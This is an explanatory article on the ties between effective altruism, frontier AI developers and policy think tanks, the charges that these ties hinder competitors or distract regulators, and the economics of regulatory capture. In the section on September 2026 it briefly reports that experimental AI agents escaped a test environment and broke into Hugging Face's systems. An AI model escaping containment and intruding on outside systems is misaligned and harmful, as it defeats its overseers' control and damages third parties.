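# Ties between effective altruism, AI companies and policy think tanks, and the claim that they serve to hinder competitors or distract regulators

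## The organisations involved and what is alleged

Effective altruism is a movement, begun around 2009, that uses evidence and calculation to decide how money and careers can do the most good. Its donors have donated to or invested in companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence. They also fund think tanks, fellowships and advocacy groups that advise governments on regulating it. Critics on the left and right say these ties end up serving the companies. Some expect the ties to produce rules that only large companies can afford to follow. Others think the ties distract regulators with speculative catastrophes, so that nobody writes rules for the harm AI does today. Defenders reply that the people involved sincerely fear the technology, and that many did so before the companies existed.

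Academics and journalists were already making the charge in 2023. By September 2026, Trump administration officials were attacking effective altruism by name from government accounts.

### How a charity movement came to AI

In 2009 two Oxford philosophers, Toby Ord and William MacAskill, founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least a tenth of their income to the most effective charities. *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) traces effective altruism to that pledge and the idea behind it, treating charity as a maths problem about lives saved per dollar. The movement's typical causes in the 2010s were malaria prevention and farm animal welfare, according to *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026). Adherents compare causes by asking how many individuals a problem affects and how badly,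 whether other donors neglect it, and whether more money would help.

Human extinction scores very high on those questions. Suppose a grant lowers the chance that everyone alive dies by one in a million. With eight billion people in the world, that saves 8,000 lives on average. If a malaria charity saves a life for about $5,000, the grant is the better buy if it costs less than $40 million. This counts only people now alive. Some effective altruists, who call themselves longtermists, also count the generations who would never be born, which makes almost any price look cheap. The weak point is the one-in-a-million estimate, because nobody can measure it and a donor who is wrong by a factor of a thousand gets a completely different answer.

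Existential risk is the movement's term for the risk that something kills humanity or permanently ruins its future. AI became its leading example because many adherents believe that a system more capable than people might pursue goals its makers never intended, and that its makers might be unable to stop it. Forlini explains that adherents went to work at the leading AI companies because they thought the technology could do enormous good as well as enormous harm, and many took jobs on safety. Those who help to build a technology they fear usually argue that somebody will build it anyway, so the builders should include people who worry about the dangers.

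### The main actors

- Coefficient Giving is the largest funder linked to effective altruism. It went by the name Open Philanthropy until November 2025, and by June of that year it had directed more than $4 billion to causes that include global health, farm animals and AI.
- Good Ventures, the foundation of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, pays for most of the grants that Coefficient Giving recommends.
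- OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, started in 2015 as a non-profit laboratory. Sam Altman runs it.
- Anthropic, which makes Claude, is the company that Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela and other former OpenAI staff founded in 2021.
- Google DeepMind is Google's AI laboratory, and Demis Hassabis is its best-known leader.
- RAND is a research corporation that has advised the US government since the 1940s.
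- The Center for Security and Emerging Technology is a think tank at Georgetown University that works on technology and national security, with Coefficient Giving among its funders.
- The Horizon Institute for Public Service places technology specialists as fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are frontier developers, companies that train the most capable models. Their best-known link to effective altruism is Open Philanthropy's gift of $30 million to OpenAI in 2017. Scribner mentions this gift and *Time* magazine's finding that Anthropic's early staff and funders had deep ties to effective altruism.

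Anthropic's leaders decline the effective altruist label. *Trump allies open new front against Anthropic CEO over AI "doomerism"* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) quotes Daniela Amodei, who told *Wired* in 2025, "I don't identify with that terminology", and Amanda Askell, an early employee and trained philosopher, who said effective altruism was "not a theme of the organization". Both speak for a company that has a reason to distance itself from an unpopular name. A person can also refuse the label and still have taken effective altruists' money or hired from their circle, so the denials do little to settle whether the ties exist.

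### Five claims in one

People usually make the accusation in a single breath. It contains at least five separate claims, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

1. The ties exist. Grants, shareholdings, jobs and friendships connect the donors, the companies and the policy bodies. Grant databases, company filings and career histories can establish this.
2. The ties give influence. Officials or legislators decide differently from how they would have decided without the advisers whom these donors fund. Showing this takes evidence about particular decisions, such as who drafted a text and whose advice an official followed.
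3. The influence changes which harms regulators attend to. This calls for a comparison, either of one government's agenda before and after the advice or of governments with more and less of it.
4. The change benefits the companies. Here the question is what the resulting rules cost each firm, set against the rules that governments would otherwise have written.
5. Somebody intends the benefit. Private documents bear on this, and so does conduct, particularly where a company or donor gives up something valuable.

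Any step in this chain can fail. A foundation may pay for a fellow whom the senator ignores. The senator may listen, but then write a law that burdens the frontier developers more than anyone else. Or the law may help them by accident. Published accusations tend to document the ties at length and rely on inference for everything after that, and the extensive documentation makes the inference seem stronger than it is.

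Most accusers use the term "regulatory capture", which means that regulation has come to serve a special interest, usually the regulated industry, instead of the public. Scholars define it in many ways but broadly agree that the industry must have influenced the policy, so a law that merely happens to suit Anthropic is not capture. Capture is harder to show in this case because much of the money comes from a foundation rather than an AI company. Accusers have to show that the foundation acts for the industry, or at least that the industry gains from what the foundation does.

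### Too much regulation, or too little

Two quite different complaints go under the same name.

In the competitor version of the claim, the ties promote rules that burden smaller or open-source rivals (open-source developers publish their models for anyone to use and alter). Economists have long studied how regulation can burden smaller competitors. The summer 2026 proposals to certify advanced models before release raise this worry. Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* (2026) notes that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already employ the lawyers, security teams and technical staff that a complex certification process would require, while startups and open-source developers would find the process much harder.

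In the distraction version of the claim, the ties draw regulators' attention away from harms that AI systems already cause, such as discrimination, fraud, loss of privacy and loss of jobs. The companies then benefit because no law is written to address those harms. A commentary in Fortune (2024) argues that the companies want the public to bear the costs of cybercrime, political misinformation and kidnapping schemes that use cloned voices, and that talk of making future AI safe helps them avoid paying.

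The alleged harm is too much regulation in the competitor version and too little in the distraction version. The two versions call for opposite remedies, and the same fact can support one while undermining the other. For example, lobbying by Anthropic for a strict licensing law would fit the competitor version, while lobbying against it would fit the distraction version. If a critic would count either as confirmation, nothing the company did could disprove the accusation, so there is good reason to ask any accuser which version they mean.

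The claims about hindering competitors and distracting regulators can both be true, but only under fairly specific conditions. Governments would have to impose costly duties concerning catastrophic risk that large companies can meet and small ones cannot. They would also have to neglect discrimination or fraud because they were preoccupied with catastrophic risk. At least one prominent accuser has described roughly this situation.

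### The accusers of 2023

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with existential risk, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who had written a well-known 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models, responded within days. They objected that the letter focused on hypothetical risks, which they linked to longtermism, and ignored the exploitation of workers, the taking of data and the concentration of power. They wanted more regulation, aimed at what companies were already doing. At that stage, the distraction claim was directed mainly at longtermist ideas and the people who held them.

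Two months later Altman, Hassabis and Dario Amodei signed a statement from the Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, that compared the risks from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. This let critics point out that the heads of three frontier developers had personally warned of extinction.

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen made the charge about hindering competitors in June, in *AI Will Save the World* (Andreessen, 2023). He compares the push for AI regulation to Prohibition, when Baptists campaigned against alcohol on principle and bootleggers got rich from the ban. In the passages SiliconANGLE (2023) quotes, AI's Baptists are "naive ideologues" and its bootleggers are "cynical operators". The bootleggers win, ending up with "regulatory capture, insulation from competition, the formation of a cartel". The comparison is more careful than many later versions because it attributes bad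 intent only to the bootleggers. An effective altruist can be sincere about extinction and still help a company that is not, so evidence of that sincerity does not refute the charge.

*The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023) describes an October 2023 *Politico* report that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen fellows who worked on AI in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The three senators leading on AI legislation under the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, each had one of these fellows working on AI or a closely related issue. So did Senator Richard Blumenthal, whose fellow had come directly from OpenAI. Critics in *Politico*'s report feared that the network's focus on long-term risk would divert Congress from "more immediate rules that would tie the hands of tech firms".

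This was strong evidence that ties exist, but weaker evidence of what they did. Blumenthal, the one senator in the account with a fellow from a frontier developer, had recently unveiled a plan to license AI. Licensing would restrict the companies tightly, so his case doesn't fit well with the claim that the ties distract regulators. It would fit better with the claim that they hinder competitors. Lazzaro also moves quickly from a foundation's grants to "Silicon Valley forces" and the commercial motives behind regulation, which assumes that the foundation and the industry want the same thing.

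Two eminent computer scientists joined in at the end of that month. Andrew Ng, who co-founded the Google Brain research team and once taught Altman at Stanford, told *The Australian Financial Review* that some large technology companies "would rather not have to try to compete with open source" and were therefore spreading fear of human extinction. According to Business Insider, Ng called this fear a weapon for lobbyists and warned that it could lead to licensing that would crush innovation. He objected only to regulation made without thought.

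In a post of 29 October, which DailyAI reproduces, Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, wrote that Altman, Hassabis and Amodei were "attempting to perform a regulatory capture of the AI industry". He accused a fellow scientist, along with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, with whom he shared the 2018 Turing Award, of "giving ammunition" to those who wanted to ban open research. Like Andreessen, he distinguished worried scientists from lobbying executives. He feared that a few companies on the American West Coast and in China would end up controlling what everybody sees and reads. LeCun is also the accuser who combined the complaint about regulatory capture with the complaint about distraction. Tech Newsday's *Meta’s chief AI scientist says fear-mongering could do more harm than good* (2023) reports him saying that talk of superintelligence diverts attention from real and imminent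 risks, including the exploitation of workers.

All of these men had a stake in the outcome. Meta was giving away the weights of its Llama models, so restrictions on open models would have hurt it directly. Ng invests in AI startups, and so does Andreessen's firm, which itself later became a large political spender on AI policy. Their interests don't refute their arguments, just as Anthropic's interests don't refute its own, but none of them is a neutral witness. The 2023 claim that companies were trying to hinder competitors had very little to do with effective altruism. Ng and LeCun accused companies, and the movement was at most in the background as the source of the fears about AI.

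### Sacks against Anthropic, October 2025

Two years later, the accusation came from inside the White House. On 14 October 2025, David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency at the time, replied to a post by Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders. *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) quotes him as saying that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and was "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem". This is a clear statement of the competitor version of the claim, as it alleges influence, benefit and intent.

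Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, extended the criticism from the company to the movement. *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Krishnan wrote of an "AI safety industrial complex" and accused safety groups of using their influence in California to make law for the whole country. He thought the effective altruism and AI safety lobby was angry at having lost influence. The investor Reid Hoffman defended Anthropic, calling it "one of the good guys", and disclosed that his firm had invested in it.

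The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"* reports that Clark first called the attack "perplexing", since Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied more fully on 21 October in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (Amodei, 2025). His main example was SB 53, a California law that requires the largest developers to publish their safety protocols and exempts any company with gross annual revenue below $500 million. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had supported that exemption and had proposed an early version of it. He added that the company preferred a single federal standard to a patchwork of state laws and had turned to California only because Congress was slow. He also wrote that tens of thousands of startups were Anthropic's customers and that "damaging that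 ecosystem makes no sense for us".

The exemption answers the charge as Sacks put it, because a startup with $20 million in revenue has no obligations under SB 53, while Anthropic, whose revenue was running at $7 billion a year, does. The argument about customers is weaker, because only startups that buy access to Claude are Anthropic's customers. A startup that trains its own model to compete with Claude is a rival, and Amodei did not say in his reply how the company views such startups. The revenue threshold in SB 53 also would not apply to certification or licensing schemes that Anthropic might support later.

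### The campaign of September 2026

By the following summer, the frontier developers were asking for much more than published protocols. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that experimental agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. About 1,300 employees of American frontier developers then signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the government to slow automated AI development. By mid-September Altman, Hassabis, Amodei and Elon Musk had all called for a slowdown.

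Sacks had by then left his White House post but still advised the president. In August he mocked what he described as Amodei's wish for a "DMV for AI", after the state offices where Americans queue for driving licences. Kahn (2026) replied in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’* that plenty of industries thrive under safety regulation. In September Sacks told Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down if they wished and to stop asking for anything in return. He preferred product liability, under which companies pay for harm their products cause, to having a regulator approve models beforehand. Constantin (2026) points out in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that Europe had already adopted strict liability rules of this kind.

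The administration then attacked the movement itself. On 14 September Trump told Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, that the idea of an AI takeover was a hoax. The Defense Department posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism". Scribner recounts that Emil Michael, the department's under secretary for research, called the ideology "pretty dystopian" on Fox News, and that Sacks spoke of a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of linked organisations whose regulations would handicap the United States. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, complained of "sanctimonious rhetoric". *Behind the Trump administration’s pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026) described an organised effort to cast effective altruists as the enemy.

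A memo that circulated in the White House the next week gives the fullest account of the argument. A political adviser to Trump who does not work in the White House wrote it, and Curi and Caputo obtained it. The adviser says effective altruism "built the AI-doom pipeline" and lists Dario and Daniela Amodei among the people who built the network. The adviser also mentions Daniela Amodei's husband, who once led a philanthropy devoted to AI safety, and calls all this "The Anthropic knot". Much of the rest of the memo concerns veganism, abortion, the moral standing of shrimp and civil rights for digital minds.

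This campaign differs from what Sacks had said in 2025. The memo's complaint is chiefly about values, and the officials' complaint is that caution would let China win. Both assume that the movement has influence, but not that Anthropic makes money from the result. A president who calls the danger a hoax because he wants faster development is hardly alleging a scheme to enrich the developers. The administration also has its own stake, since according to Forlini it worried that a slowdown might bring down a stock market that AI shares had lifted. Forlini reports a view among critics that the attack on effective altruism was itself meant to distract from public concern that might otherwise turn into law. If so, it was not working very well, as a *Politico* poll found that 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity.

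### Left, right and the safety field itself

In late October 2026 the *Stanford Review*, a conservative student newspaper, published *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* (Wang 2026), which alleges a premeditated effort to build support for a government-mandated slowdown. The article traces links between effective altruism and the leaders and funders of Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, two non-profits that helped organise the letter *Pacing the Frontier*. One of Guidelight's leaders, Page Hedley, had spoken at an effective altruism conference in 2016 and later worked as a director at Longview Philanthropy, which had received $17.9 million from a fund of Sam Bankman-Fried, the movement's most famous donor until his conviction for fraud. These links are specific and can be checked. They show that people who organised the letter had known and funded one another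 for years, but that would be equally true if they had simply reacted to the Hugging Face break-in as people with their views would.

Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) argues instead that the experts are the ones who benefit. It likens the safety field to the researchers who once advised social media companies on disinformation, and objects to proposals that would place outside evaluators inside frontier companies by law. Its examples include METR, a non-profit that tests what AI models can do, and RAND, which gets more than half of its funding from the federal government, making it harder to portray RAND as controlled by one donor. *Claude’s cultish creators see AI doom — and a big opening in DC* (Wilcox, 2026) makes the classic claim that the aim is to hinder competitors. The column appeared the week after Anthropic's record-setting public share sale,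 which it treats as the culmination of a years-long campaign to amplify fear and rig the industry's rules in the company's favour.

The most complete statement of the distraction claim from the left is Kayser-Bril's *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (2026), written for AlgorithmWatch, a European group that studies automated decisions. Tobacco companies responded to evidence of harm by asking for more research, and Kayser-Bril argues that AI executives found a better response by pointing to a bigger harm in the future. Kayser-Bril notes that a 2016 American government document and a 2021 European Commission document omit societal collapse from their lists of AI risks. In September 2023 the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated the extinction warning that company heads had signed that May and praised the voluntary rules that American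 companies had designed. Some months later she pushed to weaken the AI Act, the European Union's main AI law.

The sequence is suggestive, but ChatGPT was also released between 2021 and 2023, and that alone might have led officials to start thinking about more powerful AI. Kayser-Bril doubts that the executives met to agree on a plan, and thinks they more likely noticed how well the story worked and kept telling it. This claim about intent is weaker and more plausible than the one the tobacco comparison implies.

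Other left-wing writers care more about who writes the rules. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, thinks Trump is foolish to reject regulation, but is equally opposed to letting Anthropic and OpenAI design it. Gyauch-Lewis (2026), in *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism*, says the movement attracted rich technologists because it justified their fortunes and the oligarchy they wanted to build. This claim is about why the ties formed, and it could be right even if the ties never influenced any regulator.

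People who take existential risk seriously also criticise these ties, but for a different reason. Williams (2026), in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, argues that the movement has grown too close to AI companies and too willing to hand the future to AI. On this view, the ties serve the companies by weakening opposition to what they are building, and the neglected harm is existential catastrophe. This reverses the distraction claim, in which concern about catastrophe leads regulators to neglect other harms.

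The blogger Scott Alexander, who has long been sympathetic to effective altruism, gives the most direct rebuttal. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Alexander (2026) distinguishes the capture and distraction stories from a third, in which companies advertise the danger of their product to make it look powerful. He calls all three "clearly false" and adds that they would be remarkably stupid as corporate plots. He argues that experts with no company to protect are just as worried, citing a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, in which over half put the chance of human extinction or similar disempowerment at 10% or more. He also argues that company leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies, and notes that Amodei was discussing the subject in 2013.

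Those arguments are almost entirely about intent. They make it hard to claim that executives invented the fear of extinction to sell software or harm a rival. But they do little to weaken Andreessen's point about bootleggers, since a company can profit from a fear its founders sincerely share, and a legislator who hears mostly from people with that fear may neglect other harms even if nobody planned it.

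## How regulation could favour large companies or overlook present harms

Decades before anyone applied the idea to AI, economists worked out how a company can profit from other people's sincere fears. Their models are useful here mainly because they show that a rule helps a large company against its rivals only if it changes costs and prices in particular ways. Anyone who claims that an AI rule favours large companies can check whether it changes them in those ways.

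### Why an industry might want regulation

Most of this work goes back to George Stigler's *The theory of economic regulation* (1971). Stigler, an economist at the University of Chicago, thought that industries generally acquire regulation for their own benefit, while many people at the time believed that governments regulate industries to protect the public. He listed four things an industry may want from a government: cash, limits on new entrants, action against substitute products, and fixed prices. Cash is often not the best option, because new firms enter to collect the subsidy and existing firms have to share it. Limits on entry avoid that problem. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines, had not allowed a single new trunk line since its creation in 1938.

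Stigler tested the idea on the size and weight limits that every American state set for trucks in the early 1930s, when railways were losing short-haul freight to them. Texas and Louisiana allowed a truck to carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railway station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the train. Across the country, limits were looser where rail journeys were long, where farmers owned many trucks and where the roads were good. Those three factors accounted for about half of the variation in the limits on four-wheel trucks. The railways got some of what they wanted, but so did farmers, and reasonable concern about damage to roads seems to have mattered too.

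Regulation doesn't necessarily favour the largest firms in an industry. Stigler observed that small firms have more influence in politics than in the market. When the US government allocated oil import quotas in 1959, the smallest refiners got quotas equal to 11.4% of their daily input, while the largest got 3.8%. An AI law that exempts startups likewise favours smaller firms.

Later writers have softened the theory. An anniversary essay in ProMarket lists overclaiming first among the five weaknesses it finds in the theory. Sam Peltzman, another Chicago economist, accepts that a rule can improve health or safety and still reduce competition, according to Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022). Proving that a new drug is safe and effective is expensive, and established companies can afford it more easily than small innovators. The Dodd-Frank reforms of 2010 aimed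 to make American banks safer, but their compliance costs led many smaller banks to leave the business. A rule can therefore favour large companies even if no company asked for it, although this would not be capture in the sense that requires industry influence.

### Bootleggers and Baptists

In *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), Bruce Yandle explained how public-spirited campaigners and profiteers can end up supporting the same law. Yandle had assumed that regulators imposed absurdly expensive rules because they didn't understand economics. In 1976 he began reviewing proposed regulations for the government, and found that many regulators understood economics quite well. He also found that companies did not always oppose the costly rules, and that some feared economists like him would get rid of them.

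Andreessen's comparison goes back to this article, although Yandle's example was the laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays, which rid bootleggers of their legal competition for a day. *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect*, which Yandle published in 1999, adds that bootleggers support a ban on selling alcohol on Sundays but would not support a ban on drinking it, because they want less competition without less drinking. We therefore learn little about whether a company is a bootlegger from its support for regulation in general, and much more from the clauses it supports.

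Yandle suggested looking for clues such as rules that prescribe a particular technology instead of a required result, stricter standards for new plants than for old ones, and "grandfather clauses" that exempt existing businesses. In 1977 Congress required expensive scrubbers on all new coal-fired power plants, even those that burned clean coal. Producers of dirty coal in the eastern states celebrated, as did most environmental groups. A comparable AI law might require the exact testing procedure that one developer already uses, or require inspections for future models but not for those already on sale.

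Another of his examples shows that a company can gain from a rule even when it accepts a burden, contrary to a common defence. When the government restricted logging to protect the northern spotted owl, the timber company Weyerhaeuser had to limit logging on 320,000 acres of its own land. But the restrictions also closed more than five million acres of federal forest, and lumber prices soared. Weyerhaeuser's profits in the first quarter of 1992 were 81% higher than a year earlier.

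Much like Andreessen, the free-market think tank R Street casts AI safety advocates as the "Baptists", who sincerely believe in a regulation, rather than the "bootleggers", who profit from it. If that is right, we still need to identify which provision would benefit the bootleggers.

### Raising rivals' costs

*Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) describes conditions under which a dominant firm can profit by raising its competitors' costs. Its model has one dominant firm and a fringe of small competitors. If the dominant firm tries to ruin the others by selling below cost, it loses money now in the hope of profit later, but if it can raise their costs, it gains immediately. The small firms produce less, the price goes up, and the dominant firm benefits even if none of them closes. The paper mentions a compulsory product standard as something that might exclude rivals while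 costing the dominant firm almost nothing.

Usually the dominant firm has to follow the rule as well, so it needs the price to rise by more than its own costs do. Suppose it sells *x* units, the rule raises the market price by Δ*p*, and the firm's own cost per unit goes up by Δ*c*. If it keeps selling the same amount, its profit changes by

*x* × (Δ*p* − Δ*c*).

Nearly all of the small firms' extra cost ends up in the price if customers will pay almost anything, but if customers can easily go elsewhere, the price barely moves and the dominant firm just has a new expense. This is a serious difficulty for the claim that AI companies' ties serve to hinder competitors, because customers who can switch to a foreign model that the rule doesn't cover will limit what American developers gain from it.

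In this model, the price rises because the small firms' *marginal* cost, the cost of producing one more unit, rises. An annual audit is a fixed cost, the same whether the developer has a hundred customers or a million, so a small firm that survives it has no direct reason to raise its prices. *Raising rivals' fixed costs*, by Hviid and Olczak, points out that the traditional theory concentrated on variable costs. A fixed cost can still help the dominant firm, but by making small firms close or deterring new ones from starting.

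In *A Bidding Analysis of Special Interest Regulation*, Salop, Scheffman and Schwartz (1984) turned the model into a test. If a rule could not plausibly raise rivals' costs and bring in monopoly profits, we can reject the theory that companies sought it for that purpose. Showing that it could would not prove the theory, since the same rule may also protect the public. They acknowledged that economists had done very little empirical testing of this.

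They also showed that a rule can raise the profits of every firm in an industry, large and small, by cutting output in a way the firms could not arrange themselves. A compulsory slowdown in AI development might similarly benefit the frontier developers by sparing each the cost of keeping up with the others. Exempting startups would therefore not answer the suspicion that such a slowdown serves the frontier developers.

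### A worked example

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a law requires every AI developer to hire auditors and keep safety records, at a cost of $2 million a year. That would be 0.004% of revenue for a company that takes in $50 billion, but 10% for one that takes in $20 million, which could easily be the smaller company's entire profit.

If one added clause exempted any company with revenue below $500 million, the small company would pay nothing and the large one would still pay its $2 million. The burden would then fall on large companies, although the duties would be the same. Whether the claim that regulation hinders competitors holds therefore depends on how the rule is written, and a general complaint about "AI safety regulation" is too vague to assess.

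The exemption doesn't protect everyone, though. Suppose that compliance turns out to cost $60 million, and add a company with revenue of $600 million.

| Annual revenue | $2 million rule, no exemption | $2 million rule, exempt below $500 million | $60 million rule, exempt below $500 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 million | 10% | 0 | 0 |
| $600 million | 0.33% | 0.33% | 10% |
| $50 billion | 0.004% | 0.004% | 0.12% |

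In the last column, the middle company is in the position the startup was in before. If a frontier developer's main competitive threat comes from companies of that size, an expensive rule with a generous exemption for startups could still benefit the developer greatly.

Some laws apply to particular models rather than particular companies, for example to any model trained with more than a set amount of computation, known as a compute threshold. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, warns that a fixed threshold covers more models as the technology advances, and eventually reaches smaller firms that may be unable to comply. If training a model at the threshold costs $100 million today and the price of computation halves every two years, it will cost $12.5 million in six years. Ball would rather regulate the companies at the frontier than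 individual models.

A duty to monitor how people use a model could also shut out open models, however rich the developer is. Ball notes that developers who publish their models' weights often can't monitor use, and can't guarantee that the safeguards stay in place, since anyone with the weights can remove them. The threat to open models was closer to what LeCun and Ng feared in 2023, and a revenue threshold wouldn't protect a large company such as Meta from it.

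### Influence without bribes or plans

The theory so far assumes that someone seeks a benefit. In *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, Kwak (2014) describes how an industry can get favourable policy from regulators who take no bribes and honestly try to serve the public. He calls this cultural capture. Regulators are more easily persuaded by people they see as members of their own group, people of higher status, and people in their social circle.

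The evidence that people favour their own group is fairly solid. When experimenters sort people into groups by some trivial feature, the participants give more money to their own group. Officers in a Swiss military course trusted members of their own platoon more, even though they had been assigned to platoons at random. In American finance, 148 former employees of the regulatory agencies registered as lobbyists between 2009 and mid-2010, so people often worked as both regulators and bankers at different points in their careers. Before the financial crisis, many of those regulators accepted that what was good for the banks was good for the country.

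This might apply to AI because officials, safety researchers and company staff may share universities, friends and past employers. An official might come to think that the problems frontier developers favour are the important ones. In *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, cultural capture through status came up in seven of 17 expert interviews.

But the comparison with banking has a weakness. Kwak contrasts bank regulators with the staff of the Environmental Protection Agency, who tend to arrive with strong views about protecting the environment. Many people consider that agency free of capture by the industries it regulates. Someone who takes a fellowship in a Senate office because they are afraid of AI may be more like the agency's staff than like a bank regulator. They could have a narrow view of which harms matter and still want much stricter rules than the companies do.

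Cultural capture is also extremely hard to prove. When critics asked how anyone could show that it happens, Kwak (2016) replied in *Cultural Capture in Black and White*, "I completely concede the identification problem." Every regulatory decision has too many possible causes to isolate this one. The claim that regulators are being distracted benefits from a mechanism that needs no conspiracy, but that mechanism also leaves very little evidence.

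### Does fear of extinction crowd out other harms?

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, wrote the distraction argument out as a set of premises and tested each one. Most of them are philosophers at European universities, but Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 letter calling for a pause, so they are not entirely disinterested. They put the argument together from a *Nature* editorial, a blog post by the philosopher David Thorstad and the remarks of critics such as Gebru. It goes roughly like this:

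1. Talk of existential risk from AI has four effects:
   - (a) more hype and investment in AI;
   - (b) technology executives who dominate the public discussion of AI policy while advocating self-regulation;
   - (c) AI companies that frame the discussion around future risks;
   - (d) political leaders who aim their legislative proposals at future AI.
2. If the talk has these effects, it distracts from the real harms AI causes today.
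3. Therefore it distracts from those harms.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true. For each of the four effects, Swoboda and colleagues ask whether it exists, whether talk of existential risk caused it, and whether it would distract anyone.

They have the stronger argument on investment. Funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold from 2022 to reach $25.2 billion, but ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the funding and the worry. They also argue that wealth and power already let executives dominate policy discussions, and that executives in industries such as tobacco and energy usually played risks down. That seems right, though it doesn't rule out that AI executives found a new method.

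Their case is weaker on whether companies steer discussion towards the future. They mention that Google's chief executive called an image generator's biased output "unacceptable" and had the feature taken offline, and that a complaint accused OpenAI of using restrictive agreements to stop employees from warning regulators about safety risks. But a company can apologise for a faulty product and keep its employees quiet while also discussing extinction with senators.

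They point to legislation in California, where Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on current problems such as deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk. President Biden's executive order on AI also dealt with bias, fraud and job losses. This is good evidence against the strong claim that fear of extinction has driven present harms off the agenda. It can't show whether there would have been more or tougher laws on present harms if nobody had talked about extinction.

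In the formal version, critics also have to prove more than they need to, because it treats all four effects as one premise, which is false if any one of them doesn't occur. A critic could drop the claim about investment and rely entirely on what companies and politicians talk about.

Most of the disagreement is about premise 2, which assumes that attention to one harm comes at the expense of another. Swoboda and colleagues doubt this and cite suggestive evidence that concern about existential risk raises interest in other risks. They concede that some distraction is possible. For instance, a regulator worried about discrimination might insist that developers remove biased material from their training data, while a regulator worried about extinction might consider this useless.

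Counting a legislative committee's hearings on AI can't show whether concern about extinction has drawn attention away from present harms, because that depends on what the committee would have done otherwise. Suppose it holds ten hearings, four on extinction and six on present harms. If it would have held ten on present harms without the alarm about extinction, present harms lost four hearings. If it would have held only five, they gained one.

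Several researchers reply that the limits are real. Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026), in *Brainrot*, describe AI policy as a triage problem, in which somebody has to decide which challenges come first. They searched company documents and papers from leading AI conferences for mentions of harms. Only ten of the 18,000 papers from 2025 dealt with damage to users' thinking and mental health, such as addiction to chatbots or loss of skills. So at least some present harms get almost no attention from researchers.

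Chalkidis and Søgaard's results, however, support the distraction claim less than one might expect. The topics with the most papers were false information and discrimination, which are also present harms. They suggest that addiction gets so little attention because of legal compliance, commercial incentives, the difficulty of measuring it, the appeal of easier problems and the industry's hold on academic research. They do not list fear of extinction as a reason. They also did not count papers about losing control of AI, so we can't tell how much effort went into that topic.

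Goanta, Aletras and colleagues (2023) argue in *Regulation and NLP (RegNLP)* that two loud camps, AI safety and AI ethics, have polarised the debate and pushed regulators into hurried public relations. They think regulators should instead collect evidence from a wider range of scientists. In their view, critics of the focus on existential risk are also part of the problem.

The argument that work on existential risk takes limited resources away from present harms is probably strongest for expertise and weakest for money. A Senate office with only one AI specialist may well adopt that person's priorities. But if Coefficient Giving stopped spending on existential risk, its other causes suggest that it would more likely spend the money on preventing malaria or improving farm animal welfare than on reducing algorithmic discrimination.

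### Safety rules that companies use, and safety work they use against rules

Metcalf argued in a 2025 *AI & Society* article that AI safety regulation is particularly vulnerable to capture. According to a summary on the reference site Longterm Wiki, powerful incumbents could exploit safety rules for economic or political advantage, and the captured rules could then cause harms and injustices of their own. This is a reason to be suspicious of safety bills, but it doesn't show that anyone has exploited the vulnerability.

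In *Law Proofing the Future*, law professor Dickinson (2026) argues that laws written for a particular technology are prone to capture. A large technology company gains a lot from a favourable clause while everyone else loses only a little each, so the company fights harder. Dickinson also argues that legislators can't gather enough information about such fast-changing technology, so laws passed early often fail. Dickinson would instead rely on general law about fraud, contracts and injury wherever possible. This reasoning applies to any law written specially for AI, including one on deepfakes or biased algorithms. If it is right, it counts against many of the laws that critics of the focus on existential risk want, as well as those that effective altruists want.

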